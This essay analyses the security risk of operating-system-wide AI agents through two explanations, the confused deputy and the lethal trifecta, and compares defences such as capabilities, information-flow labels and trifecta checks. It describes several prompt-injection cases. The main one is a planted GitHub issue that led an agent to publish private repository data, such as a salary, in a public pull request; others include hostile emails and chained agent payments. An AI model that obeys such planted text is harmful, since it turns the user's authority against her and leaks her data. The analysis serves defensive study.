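# Confused deputy or lethal trifecta: two explanations of the risk from operating-system-wide AI agents

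## Operating-system-wide agents and two explanations of their risk

An operating-system-wide agent is an AI system that can see and act across a user's apps and files. The user states a goal in ordinary language, and the agent works towards it much as a person at the keyboard would, by looking at the screen, opening programs, clicking, typing and moving files. The agent is built on a large language model, a program that continues text, and developers connect the model to tools that carry out the actions it writes down. An assistant inside one app has a narrower reach. For example, a writing aid in a word processor can read and change the open document but cannot access the user's mailbox.

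Several large companies offer such agents in late 2026. Anthropic's Claude can operate desktop apps on macOS and Windows in a beta version. According to Anthropic's *Let Claude use your computer in Cowork*, a help page for the company's agent product, Claude first tries a connector (a direct link to a service such as Gmail or Slack), then a browser, and operates the screen directly only when neither works. ChatGPT Work, which OpenAI launched on 9 July 2026, gathers material from connected apps, can work on a project for hours and runs tasks on a schedule. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT is now a partner for your most ambitious work* (2026), it also clicks, types and moves files in the background on a Mac or a Windows PC. Google's *Let Gemini tackle repetitive chores on your Mac* announces much the same ability for Gemini, which works in a background window while the user does something else.

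A single release can extend an agent from one app to the whole desktop. On 1 October 2026, GitHub (2026) released a public preview of a feature that lets Copilot, a coding assistant, control desktop apps. Copilot can now use programs unrelated to coding, including old ones that other software can operate only through the screen.

### App isolation and the agent's authority

App isolation is the operating system's rule that one app cannot read another app's data or act in its name without permission, so a malicious game on a phone cannot simply open the user's messages. Desktop computers apply the rule more loosely. On Windows, a program normally inherits the permissions of the account that started it, as IlSoftware.it's *Windows 11 mette gli agenti AI in sandbox* explains. On macOS, an app must ask for accessibility access before it can control the computer, and Apple's *Mac User Guide* warns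 that granting it also gives the app access to contacts, calendar and other information.

An operating-system-wide agent needs the access that isolation blocks. OpenAI's *Computer Use*, the documentation for this feature of its coding agent Codex, lists two macOS permissions that the user must grant. Screen Recording lets the agent see an app's window, and Accessibility lets it click and type there. Once the user has granted both, macOS lets the agent read something in one app and act on it in another.

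In security engineering, a program's authority is the set of files, accounts and actions open to it. An agent's authority is larger than the permission dialogs suggest, because it includes whatever the user can do in every app the agent operates. NVIDIA's *From Assistant to Adversary* defines a computer use agent as one that acts on a machine with the same access and permissions as the signed-in user. If that user has logged in to a bank and an employer's payroll site, an agent that controls the browser can reach both. OpenAI tells users that websites may treat the agent's clicks and form submissions as coming from the user's own account. The sum of all these rights is the agent's merged authority.

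*A Systematization of Security Vulnerabilities in Computer Use Agents* (Jones, Severi and colleagues, 2025), a paper by Microsoft researchers, describes the usual arrangement, in which an agent works in a session the user has already opened, with the login cookies in place, and never has to ask for a password between tasks. The services it uses cannot reliably tell its actions from the user's, so the records after an incident may show only what looks like ordinary customer activity. The researchers tested mainly Operator, an agent that OpenAI has since withdrawn, but ChatGPT can still work in the user's regular Chrome browser, on sites where the user is already signed in, according to OpenAI's *Using your computer and browser*.

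Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all let the user choose which apps the agent may access. This narrows the agent's authority, but does not strictly confine its actions to those apps. Anthropic states that there is no sandbox, or closed environment, between Claude and the user's applications, so a link that Claude clicks in the email app may open in Chrome even if the user never approved Chrome. Anthropic can keep Claude from seeing the Chrome window but cannot stop the link from opening. OpenAI bars Codex from operating terminal apps, where a user types commands directly to the computer, and from operating Codex itself, since either could let the agent get around the product's security rules. Approving an app also does not determine on whose behalf the agent is using it at a given moment.

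An agent does not have to run under the user's account. Copilot Actions, an experimental agent for Windows, runs under its own. During the preview, it can open only a limited set of the user's personal folders, such as Documents and Pictures, according to Microsoft's *Securing AI agents on Windows* (2025). On 7 October 2026, Microsoft made a broader tool, Microsoft Execution Containers, generally available. Developers can use it to limit an agent from outside the AI software. IlSoftware.it reports that one option, for agents that need a graphical interface, provides a Windows account and session separate from the user's.

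### Prompt injection

An agent's broad authority matters more because people other than the user write much of what it reads, and some of them may try to steer it. Prompt injection is text planted in content an agent reads, which the agent then follows as if it were an instruction. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison named it after SQL injection, an attack in which someone types database commands into, say, the name field of a web form, and a carelessly written program passes them to the database as part of its own command.

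The attack depends on how a language model processes text. The model receives one sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words coded as numbers. Before each step, the software around the model assembles that sequence from the developer's standing instructions, the user's request and whatever the agent has gathered so far, such as an email, a web page or a screenshot. The model computes a likely continuation, and the software carries it out as the next action, such as a click or a command to open a file. The software then adds the result to the sequence and repeats the cycle until the task is done.

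No component in this cycle treats the user's words as commands and the email's words only as data. Developers mark where each piece of text begins and train models to give more weight to the user's words, but the marks reach the model as more tokens, and the training only shifts probabilities. A request in an email may therefore lead the model to continue as though the user had made it. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, writes that models cannot reliably judge an instruction's importance by its source. *Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) goes further, claiming that the model cannot tell its inputs apart at all. Willison's wording fits the behaviour better, since the same planted text may work on one attempt and fail on the next.

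Programs can prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the data to the database separately, so that the database never runs the data as a command. A language model has no separate input for data. Prompt injection also differs from jailbreaking, in which users try to get a model to break its maker's rules. In prompt injection, someone else writes the malicious text and the user is the victim. Willison therefore objects when developers confuse the two and conclude that the model's maker should solve the problem.

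On a desktop, almost anything visible can carry planted text. Jones and colleagues count the screen as a route of attack, including tooltips and banners, because agents interpret screenshots. Microsoft similarly warns customers in *Experimental Agentic Features* that malicious content in a document or interface element can override an agent's instructions, which may lead to data theft or malware installation.

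Operating systems have defences against hostile programs because their designers assumed that some programs would be hostile. Li and colleagues took 116 mechanisms from operating-system textbooks and looked for equivalents in AI agents. They found that 11 had an equivalent that held up and 65 had none, and most of the missing ones were protections. In tests on three command-line coding agents, they also found that the checks were in individual tools, so an agent could use the command shell to write a file that the file tool had refused to write. The study leaves out agents that work through the screen, so its counts are weak evidence about Claude or ChatGPT on a desktop. But those agents share the basic design, in which text from every source reaches one model and the model's output runs with the user's authority.

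One of the ordinary uses OpenAI lists for ChatGPT Work is a scheduled task that updates a presentation when new feedback arrives by email. Suppose a colleague writes that the sales figure on the third slide is out of date and gives the new one. The agent reads the message in the mail program, opens the presentation in another program and corrects the slide, as the user wanted. The colleague may have no right to edit that file, and under app isolation the mail program could not have changed it. But anyone who has the user's address can email her, and the agent cannot reliably tell feedback she would welcome from a request she would refuse, or confine a stranger's request to the slides.

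### The confused deputy and the lethal trifecta

Security writers explain this risk in two ways. The older explanation comes from *The Confused Deputy* (1988), in which the operating-system designer Norm Hardy described how a user got a compiler to overwrite its owner's billing records. A confused deputy is a program that has authority and is led to use it for someone who lacks it. In an operating-system-wide agent, this explanation puts the fault in merged authority, because the agent brings all of the user's rights to every action, no matter whose words prompted it. Semgrep, a security company, explicitly applies the explanation to agents in *Security Like It's 1977* (2026) and expects them to make confused deputies more common.

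Willison put forward the other explanation, the lethal trifecta, in June 2025. The name refers to an agent that combines private data, untrusted content and a way to communicate externally (an outbound channel). An attacker can trick any such agent into fetching the data and sending it out, so the remedy is to make sure that no agent has all three. Willison counts even a request to load an image, or a link that the user clicks, as an outbound channel, because either can carry stolen text to an attacker's server.

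### Four questions for each case

Either explanation is easy to fit to an attack that has already happened. A fair comparison needs the same questions every time:

1. Did the explanation predict the attack?
2. Did it tell this agent from safer ones?
3. What fix does it suggest?
4. Would that fix have worked, and at what cost?

An explanation predicts a harm only if it identifies the weakness from facts about the agent's design that people could have known beforehand, and points to the kind of harm that followed. The lethal trifecta concerns data theft, so it gives no warning of a hostile email that only puts a false figure on the user's slide, since no data leaves her computer. The confused deputy covers this harm because the sender uses the user's right to edit the file.

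Nearly every useful agent holds some authority that it could misuse. Someone who called them all confused deputies would therefore never miss an attack, but would never help a user choose between two products. Judged by how much authority it has, Copilot Actions, with its own account and access to a few folders, is safer than Claude on an open desktop because it can do less. The lethal trifecta may not distinguish them. A Documents folder is full of private data, and if both agents also read untrusted content and have an outbound channel, both fail the test.

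The questions about fixes need separate answers because a good prediction does not always come with a good repair. Willison lists fourteen leaks that researchers demonstrated between April 2023 and February 2025 in commercial AI products, including ChatGPT, Slack and an earlier Microsoft Copilot. He reports that vendors promptly fixed almost all of them, usually by closing the route through which the data had left. That repair stops the leak without addressing why the attack succeeded. The model may still treat planted text as instructions, and if the product lets it delete files or send payments, an attacker can try to trigger those actions. Hardy had the opposite problem, because he knew exactly why his compiler had gone wrong but the first repairs he thought of still fell short.

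The test should consider what the user loses from a repair, because removing the feature always works. Willison advises people who combine tools themselves to avoid the three-part combination entirely, but he also says that access to private data is one of the most common reasons for giving an agent tools. NVIDIA recommends that designers assume an attacker can control what the model writes. For an agent that must run without human oversight, it recommends an isolated virtual machine, a simulated computer inside the real one, with limited network access and little access to the user's data. An agent confined this way could do far less damage after a hostile email, but it would need some new way to reach the mailbox and the presentation to do what the user wanted.

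## The Tymshare compiler: what a confused deputy is

The compiler in Norm Hardy's story ran at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. A compiler translates the program a person writes into instructions the machine can run. Hardy published the story about eleven years after the events and described it as nearly true, with inessential details changed.

The compiler was in a system directory called SYSX. A user who ran it could name a file to receive debugging output. Tymshare's staff also had the compiler collect statistics on which language features people used and write them to a file called STAT, also in SYSX. To allow this, they gave the compiler a "home files license", which let it write to any file in its own directory.

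SYSX also contained BILL, the file of billing records. Someone learned its name and typed it as the destination for the debugging output. The compiler passed the name to the operating system in a request to open the file for writing. The operating system checked the compiler's rights, found the licence and opened the file. The compiler then wrote debugging output over the billing records.

The operating system applied its rule correctly, and the compiler put the output where the user had asked. The user did not have permission to change BILL, but the request succeeded because the compiler did.

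### Why the obvious repairs fail

The simplest repair is for the compiler to check the file name before using it, but Hardy rejects three such checks. The compiler could refuse to write outside the user's own directory, but users had good reasons to send output elsewhere. It could refuse any file in SYSX, but that directory did not exist when programmers wrote the debugging code, and some users with proper access to SYSX might want their output there. It could refuse only BILL, but SYSX contained other sensitive files, and someone would have to change the compiler whenever a new one appeared.

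The debugging code was correct when written, but became wrong when the staff added the licence for a different part of the program. To notice the danger, they would have had to examine every situation in which the compiler wrote a file. The rules for opening files were also growing more complicated, and the last time Hardy wrote them down, they had fourteen "and"s and "or"s. Each new permission created security holes in safe programs, and each new restriction broke working ones.

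Tymshare then added a system call, a request from a program to the operating system, that let a program "switch hats" and choose which of its two authorities to use. The compiler could now open STAT under its licence and the debugging file under the user's authority, so a request to write debugging output to BILL would fail.

This repair would have prevented the loss of the billing records, but it did not extend well. Some of Tymshare's applications needed more than two authorities. Programs also held kinds of authority unrelated to files, and Hardy's team saw no obvious way to generalise the call to cover them. The changes spread through the system.

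### Authority from two sources

Hardy traces the problem to the compiler's two sources of authority, the user who ran it and its licence. The compiler needed the licence to write statistics and the user's authority to write debugging output, but its code could not specify which one a given request relied on. The operating system opened the file if either authority was sufficient.

Later writers call this ambient authority. Miller, Yee and Shapiro (2003), in *Capability Myths Demolished*, define it as authority "that is exercised, but not selected, by its user". They compare it to a world with doors but no keys, where a door opens by itself for anyone entitled to pass, and someone running an errand for a stranger cannot have the door check only the stranger's rights. File permissions in Unix, the family of operating systems that includes macOS, work this way. A program asks to open a file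 by name, and the request succeeds or fails without the program presenting any credential.

With keys, the compiler could hold one key to its own records and accept another from the user for the debugging file. Miller and colleagues warn that keys alone do not guarantee safety. A program that tries every key it has until one works is as easy to misdirect as Hardy's compiler.

Anyone who ran the compiler gave it all of their own authority, although it needed only to read one file and write one or two others. A dishonest compiler could have used that authority to delete the user's files. Hardy calls this the Trojan horse and treats it as the companion problem to the confused deputy. The Tymshare compiler was honest, but its user turned it against its owner.

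### Capabilities

Hardy's solution is a capability, a reference that both names a resource and grants the right to use it. Tymshare's staff would give the compiler a capability to STAT when they installed it. A user who wanted debugging output would pass the compiler a capability to the file that should receive it. The compiler would use its own capability to write the statistics and the user's to write the debugging output.

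The attack fails in this arrangement because the user has no capability to BILL to pass on. Typing the file's name achieves nothing, since a name carries no rights. The same capability both identifies a file and grants permission to write to it, a property that Miller and colleagues call "no designation without authority". The compiler needs no list of forbidden files, so the staff can add files to SYSX without revising the compiler.

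Unix file descriptors come close to this. When a program opens a file, it receives a number that stands for the open file and what the program may do with it, and it can pass this descriptor to another program. Miller and colleagues consider descriptors nearly equivalent to capabilities. A University of Texas lecture on Hardy's paper shows how they could fix the compiler. A small launcher program with limited rights opens the debugging file and passes the descriptor to the compiler. If the file is BILL and the launcher has no right to write to it, opening it fails before the compiler starts.

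Hardy's company, Key Logic, built the KeyKOS operating system on capabilities. His team had feared that capabilities would use up most of the storage, but he reports that capability systems were usually smaller than equivalent systems with access lists, because capabilities replaced many special-purpose mechanisms. He gives no figures, and he was describing his own company's product. He also warns that when systems added capabilities to traditional protections, the combined disadvantages sometimes outweighed the gains. Anyone adding capabilities to a present-day desktop would face the same difficulty.

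### Close's argument against access lists

An access list is a record attached to a resource of who may do what with it. Hardy left it as an exercise for the reader to show that access lists do not solve the compiler's problem. Tyler Close took up the question in *ACLs don't* (2009), an HP Laboratories technical report. He argues that access lists cannot produce correct decisions when more than two principals (parties with their own rights) are involved, because the necessary information is lost from one message to the next.

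If a user asks the operating system directly for BILL, it refuses because the user is not on BILL's list. If the user gives the name to the compiler instead, the compiler makes the request, and the system grants it because the compiler is on the list. Nothing in the request shows that the user chose the file. Taking the compiler off BILL's list would protect that file, but the compiler must remain on STAT's list to do its job, so a user could overwrite the statistics instead.

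Close's paper attributes two attacks on websites to the same error. Waterken's *The Confused Deputy rides again!* explains the connection. A browser works for its user and also for every site the user visits. When it sends a request to a site, it automatically attaches the cookies that show the user has logged in there. In cross-site request forgery, a malicious page makes the browser send a request to, say, the user's mail service, which accepts it as the user's own. In clickjacking, an attacker can lay an invisible page over a game so that a click meant for the game starts a webcam recording.

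Websites commonly prevent request forgery by putting an unguessable secret in their forms and refusing any request that lacks it. The secret acts somewhat like a capability, since a malicious page cannot supply it. Waterken recommends a similar defence against clickjacking, which puts a secret in the address of any page with sensitive buttons. The defence against forgery works with ordinary browsers, which suggests that developers can use explicit authority without rebuilding the whole system.

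The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy rejected Close's paper. In a mailing-list exchange about web standards, Miller (2009) wrote that he knew of no paper that answered the confused-deputy analysis. He argued that a rival defence, in which the browser reports a request's origin to the website, only moved the problem elsewhere. Maciej Stachowiak of Apple doubted that the literature Miller cited had settled how to design security systems.

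Jerry Leichter replied more specifically in 2015, objecting that supporters of capabilities extend their own model to meet criticism but never let the other side extend access lists, and that they pick examples that suit them. As a counterexample he recalled VMS, an operating system that combined a file's own list with others, including one tied to the running program. Frantz (2015) answered in a mailing-list post titled *Capability Myths Demolished*, after the paper by Miller and colleagues, that the paper had used no extensions and that systems of the kind it described dated from the 1970s. In the same discussion, Gutmann (2015) wrote more harshly that carefully chosen examples and untested solutions can "demolish" any myth.

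Leichter's objection weakens the claim that access lists can never be repaired, but it does not show that ordinary access lists are adequate. A list tied to the compiler still does not show whom the compiler is working for at a given moment. An operating system that received the user's identity with each request could refuse to overwrite BILL, because it would then have the information that Close says access lists lose. The switch between hats worked for the same reason. Which repair is easier to build and maintain remains in dispute, and Gutmann is right that a neat example cannot settle that.

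### What capabilities leave open

The claim that capabilities prevent confused-deputy attacks also needs qualifying. In *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, Rajani, Garg and Rezk (2016) proposed what they believe is the first formal definition of a program free from such attacks. The definition requires that, for every protected file, either the attacker cannot influence the file's final contents or the attacker could have written the same contents there directly.

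They applied the definition to a very small programming language. Ordinary access control allowed the compiler attack and capabilities blocked it, as Hardy had argued. But capabilities failed when the deputy already had permission to write to a protected file and the attacker influenced only what went into it. In the researchers' example, a program copies a value from a place the attacker controls into one the attacker cannot reach, which they compare to SQL injection through a web server. They proved that capabilities stop every attack, but only under restrictions that make the language useless for almost all practical purposes.

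Their alternative is provenance tracking. The system labels each value with the least trusted source that contributed to it and blocks writes to a protected file when the value's label is not trusted enough. If the labels also account for sources that influenced which branch of the program runs, the method prevents every confused-deputy attack in their language, but it adds work while the program runs.

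Programmers can also design a deputy that undoes the benefit of capabilities. Karp (2026), in *Confused deputy*, asked a mailing list whether anyone had proved that the vulnerability is impossible in a capability system. William Leslie replied that it can still occur, because a deputy can keep its own capabilities in a table and let the client choose one. Miller added that a deputy is safe if it refers to resources only through capabilities, but that many normal programs do not meet this severe restriction. He thought most of those programs were safe anyway, though this argument could not prove it.

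### From the compiler to the agent

Confused deputies also occur between apps on a phone, despite app isolation. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (2026) describes an Android app that has no permission to read the phone's location but obtains it through the system settings app, which has that permission. The attacking app has to find another app that has the permission and will respond to its request, but an attacker who uses an operating-system-wide agent doesn't need to search for one.

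*Proof-of-Continuity* (2026) reduces Hardy's case to four conditions: the user lacks a right, the deputy has it, the user sends the deputy a request, and the deputy uses the right because of that request. The same pattern can describe an agent. Let Pᵢ be the set of app *i*'s rights, and let U be the agent's merged authority, the union of these sets. A deputy attack occurs when content from app *i* causes the agent to use a right that is in U but not in Pᵢ.

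Suppose the agent operates 20 apps with 5 distinct rights each, so U contains 100 rights. Under app isolation, a malicious message in one app could misuse at most that app's own 5 rights. Through the agent, it can also reach the other 95. Across all 20 apps, that makes 20 × 95 = 1,900 pairs of an app and a right that isolation would have kept apart. If the user limits the agent to four apps, U shrinks to 20 rights, each app's content can reach 15 new ones, and the total falls to 4 × 15 = 60.

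Limiting the apps therefore greatly reduces the possible damage, but it does not help the agent decide whose request it is carrying out. In a reply to Miller (2026), in *Gemini discusses Confused Deputy*, the computer scientist Alan Karp says that giving programs the fewest possible rights solves other problems and has nothing to do with confused deputies. He defines a confused deputy as one that uses its permissions on a resource that someone else has designated. By that definition, an agent with 20 rights can be a confused deputy just as easily as one with 100.

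The count also treats all rights as equal, although the right to send payments matters more than the right to change the wallpaper. It leaves out attacks within a single app, too. A mail program can read, delete and send the user's messages, but a stranger who writes to her can only deliver one. If a stranger's email leads the agent to empty the mailbox, the agent has used only the mail program's rights, so this does not meet the condition for an attack. Comparing the action with the rights of the person who wrote the text fixes this, and a stranger who has none of the 100 rights then gains access to all of them rather than 95.

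In another respect, the condition is too broad. It counts the colleague's welcome correction to the sales slide as an attack, because an email caused an action outside the mail program's rights. Rajani and colleagues had the same problem with the compiler, because a user who submits a longer program legitimately changes the billing file by increasing the bill. Their definition therefore excludes operations that the deputy marks as endorsed, meaning that it acts on someone else's input on purpose.

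An agent's user endorses actions in ordinary language, which seldom sets exact limits. "Update the slides when feedback arrives" covers a corrected figure but probably not a deleted slide. *Beyond Proof of Possession* (2026) defines the confused-deputy attack to include the use of rights that the requester has but deliberately left out of the request. Under this definition, if a user asks only for corrections and the agent deletes another file, that can count as a confused-deputy attack even though she could have deleted the file herself. Researchers dispute whether the term fits an agent that has only its own user's rights, and *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) would exclude such an agent because its user already has the right.

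Running the agent under the user's account makes Close's problem worse, because neither the email's author nor the agent appears on the presentation's access list as a separate party. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes a longer version of this failure. A user lets an agent summarise the invoices in an inbox, and one message asks for a payment. The agent hands the request to a finance agent without passing on its own read-only restriction. The payment service receives a valid credential and pays. It can verify which program is calling, but it has no way to detect that an email prompted the call.

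*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) proposes limiting a deputy to the rights that everyone in its chain has. This would stop the finance agent if the restriction to reading stayed attached to the chain. It does little for a single agent that runs as the user, because both have all 100 rights in the example above and the agent would keep them all. Adding the mail program to the chain whenever the agent has read an email would cut the number to 5, but the agent could then no longer correct the slide.

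Capabilities have the weakness that Leslie described. If an agent has a capability for each of the user's apps and a language model picks one based on the text it has read, anyone who can write some of that text can influence the choice. Capability-style defences such as CaMeL try to prevent this by fixing the agent's plan before it reads the screen. The false sales figure is harder to stop, because the user has already chosen the presentation and told the agent to change it, and the sender influences only the number the agent enters.

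Provenance tracking would catch the false figure because it came from the email. But each of the agent's actions depends on the model's whole input, so after one untrusted message, a strict tracker would have to label everything the agent does as untrusted. It would then block the payment the user would refuse, but also the correction she asked for, unless she had endorsed that particular change.

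## The GitHub issue attack of 2025: what the lethal trifecta is

GitHub is a website where programmers store code in repositories, or project folders, and work on it together. Anyone can read a public repository, but only people the owner admits can read a private one. Anyone with an account can normally file an issue, such as a bug report, on a public repository. A pull request is a proposed change to a repository's files, and anyone can read the pull requests on a public repository.

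GitHub also provides a server for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to outside services. The server gives an agent tools to read repositories, handle issues and open pull requests. In May 2025, *GitHub MCP Exploited*, a report by the security company Invariant Labs, showed how a stranger could use an agent connected to this server to read a user's private repositories.

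The researchers, Marco Milanta and Luca Beurer-Kellner, set up an account with a public repository for a simple Pac-Man game and several private repositories of personal material. They filed an issue on the game's repository, worded as a friendly suggestion for giving its author more publicity. The account's owner, using Claude Desktop with the Claude 4 Opus model, only had to ask the agent to look at the open issues. Claude read the planted issue, fetched information from the private repositories and put it into a pull request on the game's repository. Anyone could then read the name of a private project, the owner's salary and the owner's plan to move to South America.

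heise online's *Attack via GitHub MCP server* explains that the agent could read the private repositories because the server works on the user's account. The attack did not depend on a programming error. Invariant Labs therefore argued that GitHub could not solve the problem by patching the server, and that any agent using it was exposed, whatever the model.

Claude Desktop asks the user to confirm each tool call by default, which could have stopped the theft, but Invariant Labs reports that many users choose "Always Allow" and stop watching. The requests would also have looked ordinary. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026), which classifies injection attacks, puts this one among those that stay on topic and preserve the user's task, since the theft happened during the GitHub work the user had requested.

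Invariant Labs staged its attack as a demonstration, but other people have planted similar text in real attacks. Of 43 attacks listed in *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents* (2026), a study of hidden text on GitHub, 24 addressed a specific agent that the project runs, and 17 of those addressed an agent that sorts incoming issues. Nineteen of the 43 targeted repositories belonging to Microsoft, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, GitHub or Elastic. Some asked the agent to send access credentials to an outside server. These figures count attempts, whether or not the agent obeyed.

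### Willison's definition

Willison (2025) was already calling the attack the lethal trifecta on the day Invariant Labs published it. He had worried that users would connect several MCP servers, one with private data, another that exposed the agent to hostile text, and perhaps a third that could send data out. GitHub's server did all three by itself. He wrote that he did not know the best fix.

His post of 16 June 2025 defined the lethal trifecta in full. An agent has it if the agent can access the user's private data, text or images that an attacker controls can reach the model by any route, and the agent can communicate externally in a way that someone could use to steal data.

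The definition is about what an agent can do, so a user can apply it before any attack and without knowing anything about the model. She needs only a list of the agent's tools and what each can reach.

Willison distrusts the usual alternative, a "guardrail" product that tries to detect malicious text. Vendors often claim to catch 95% of attacks, but Willison writes that "in web application security 95% is very much a failing grade". An attacker can keep rewording the same request until one version gets through. If a filter had a 95% chance of catching each attempt independently, someone who filed 20 differently worded issues would have about a 64% chance of getting at least one through (1 − 0.95²⁰). Real attempts are not independent, and an attacker who learns from failures may do better.

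Bhattarai and Vu (2026), in *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries*, argue more generally against relying on training or filters. They argue that if a model receives commands and data in one stream, and only the text itself indicates which is which, some hostile text will pass for a command with a probability above zero. Their proof is a sketch and gives no rate. A success rate of one in a million would satisfy the theorem, so the theorem supports Willison's refusal to treat filters as a guarantee but not his claim that an attacker can "easily" trick an agent. Invariant Labs says many off-the-shelf detectors missed its attack, although it did not name them and was promoting a rival product.

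Willison had written about research on how developers can redesign an application to resist injection. People who combine ready-made tools cannot make such changes, so he advised them to avoid combining all three parts. Guidance written by staff at Amazon's cloud business and the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, now gives companies similar advice, which is to keep any one component from having all three, according to Help Net Security's *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control* (2026).

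### The trifecta as a condition on information flow

*Formalization of security* (Barthe, 2026) gives the two basic policies for controlling where information goes inside a system. Secrets must not flow to public components (confidentiality), and data from untrusted components must not flow to trusted ones (integrity). The lethal trifecta arises when an agent can break both policies at once, by letting untrusted text influence what it does and then publishing a secret. An agent does not have the trifecta if it reads strangers' issues and replies in public but handles no secrets, or if it summarises private files for their owner but publishes nothing.

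Microsoft's *Information-flow control* applies this reading to the GitHub attack. Software outside the model labels everything the agent reads as trusted or untrusted, and as public or private. The agent's context, meaning all the text the model has received so far, takes the more restrictive label each time the agent reads something. It starts as (trusted, public), becomes (untrusted, public) when the agent reads the issue, and becomes (untrusted, private) when it reads the private repository. A policy forbids an agent with that last label from posting to a public channel, so the pull request fails whichever source the agent reads first.

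The provenance tracker described for the compiler would block any protected write that untrusted text had influenced. Microsoft's rule is narrower. Because the sales slide is not a public channel, the rule would let an agent correct it after reading a colleague's email, but it would also let the agent add a false figure supplied by a stranger.

Theft by injection requires all three parts of the trifecta, but their presence does not guarantee it. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) expresses a successful theft as S ∧ T ∧ A ∧ E ∧ R, where ∧ means "and". The agent must have access to a secret (S), something must trigger the malicious behaviour (T), the agent must have authority to act (A), a permitted route must lead out (E), and the attacker must be able to receive the result (R). The formula describes a model with hidden malicious behaviour, but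 it also fits injection if the planted text acts as the trigger. Willison's definition covers S and E, and the untrusted content makes T possible, although the model can still ignore the planted text.

Models sometimes refuse malicious instructions. *GitInject* (2026) tested prompt injection against agents that run automatically on GitHub. Issues that asked for an access token failed against two agents, one built on Claude and one on Gemini. Cline, another coding agent, obeyed an issue disguised as a routine check and exposed the names of its owner's private repositories. An agent that refuses one malicious issue may still obey another that is worded differently.

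Restricting what an agent can send out can also stop the theft. In August, GitHub (2025) began scanning what agents send to public repositories through its hosted server, and by default it blocks any call that contains an exposed credential. This would probably not have stopped the Pac-Man attack, in which the agent published a salary and a travel plan. Software can recognise a credential by its format, but it has far more difficulty recognising private information like this.

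Leaks also happen without an attacker. Markovic (2026), in *AI coding agents leaked 13,000 internal company screenshots to public GitHub repos*, describes agents that posted internal images from more than 300 organisations, including billing records. An agent can therefore disclose private data by mistake even without exposure to untrusted content, one part of the trifecta.

### Where the deputy appears

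The deputy condition requires that content from app *i* lead the agent to use a right outside Pᵢ, the app's own set of rights. Suppose app *i* is GitHub. The agent read a private repository and opened a pull request, using only rights in GitHub's set. The attack therefore does not meet the condition, even though it published the user's salary.

This conclusion follows from how GitHub groups permissions. The "repo" permission grants full access to both public and private repositories, according to GitHub's *Scopes for OAuth apps*. Many of the MCP server's tools require it (server documentation, GitHub, 2026). One credential covers both the Pac-Man game and the private material, so an app-level analysis shows no boundary between them.

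If *i* stands for a repository instead, the agent is a confused deputy. An issue in the game's repository caused the agent to read a different repository, using a right outside the game's own set. The pull request crossed no boundary, since the agent opened it in the repository where the issue was. The stranger could have proposed a change there without the agent's help. But the stranger lacked the right to read the private repositories, and the agent supplied it.

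A finer division also produces false alarms. Suppose a maintainer asks the agent to fix a bug that a stranger reported, and the cause is in a private library. A public issue has led the agent to read a private repository, which meets the condition even though the maintainer wants this. As with the sales slide, the analysis has to take into account what the user endorsed.

What counts as one resource matters for databases too. In July, Willison (2025) described an attack on the MCP server of Supabase, a database service. A developer asks a coding assistant to list the latest support tickets, which contain messages from customers. The assistant reads them with a credential that bypasses row-level security, the rules on who may see which rows. If the whole database counts as one resource, a customer's message crosses no boundary. It does cross one if each row counts separately, because a customer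 who may see only a few rows can direct an assistant that sees them all.

Whether an agent has the lethal trifecta depends on how finely someone divides the data. If "private data" means anything in the GitHub account that is not public, and "outbound channel" means any way of writing to GitHub, an agent with an ordinary credential always has all three parts. Microsoft's labels separate repositories by visibility, so an agent that works only on public repositories or only on private ones can continue without interruption.

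Still finer labels can reveal a leak that the public/private labels miss. In Microsoft's example, an agent answers Alex's email. Priya has sent Alex a preview of the quarterly sales, and Marco, a colleague who may not see the figures yet, has written to ask about them. Both messages are private, but if each also has a list of permitted readers, a reply based on both may go only to people on both lists. Priya's message lists Alex and Priya, and Marco's lists Alex and Marco, so the software stops the agent from sending the figures to Marco without approval.

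*Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) tries to cover both explanations by claiming that any injection that causes real harm must either send private data to an unauthorised destination or let untrusted content trigger something outside the capabilities the agent was given. The GitHub theft meets the first condition. The false sales figure meets neither, because the user allowed the agent to edit the slide and the agent sent no data out. The claim holds only if someone defines the agent's capabilities narrowly enough to exclude a wrong number, which is hardly practical.

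### An automatic check for the trifecta

Bernstein, a program that starts and coordinates coding agents, turns Willison's definition into a rule. According to Bernstein's *Lethal-trifecta security model*, each tool can carry tags for private data, untrusted input and external communication. Before starting an agent, Bernstein combines the tags of all the agent's tools and refuses to start it if all three are present. Two tools can be enough, because a tool that reads files carries the private-data tag, while one that fetches web pages carries the untrusted-input tag and, since a web address can contain stolen text, the external-communication tag. Bernstein treats an unfamiliar tool as carrying all three.

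The check runs before the model receives any text, so an attacker's text cannot influence the result. By default, 16 of the 19 connections to coding agents that come with Bernstein carry all three tags, so operators must either restrict what those agents can do or switch the check to a mode that only records a warning. The documentation recommends the warning mode for people trying out unfamiliar tools.

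Bernstein's documentation acknowledges that the check cannot distinguish a comment on a public issue from one on a private issue, since both use the same tool and differ only in the argument the agent supplies. It would therefore treat the Pac-Man theft and a harmless note to colleagues alike. The default tags suggest that the check could also miss a real risk. Fetching an issue counts as untrusted input and external communication but not as private data. A set of tools limited to fetching issues and posting comments would pass, even if the credential behind them also gave access to issues in private repositories. An agent could then copy a private issue into a public comment.

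### The four questions

Willison's definition did not strictly predict this attack, since he first applied the name to it afterwards, though he did say that an earlier post of his on MCP had warned of exactly this kind of theft. A better test of the definition came in 2026, when Levi's *GitLost* reported that an outsider could plant an issue in an organisation's public repository and get GitHub's own Agentic Workflows to disclose data from the organisation's private ones. The agent posted the data in a public comment, according to Swiss IT Magazine's *GitLost*. This agent met the definition Willison had published a year earlier.

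Someone using the confused deputy explanation could have predicted both attacks, but only by examining access repository by repository. GitHub's documentation gave enough information to do that, because it stated that one permission covered both public and private repositories. Someone who checked only the boundary between apps would have found nothing wrong.

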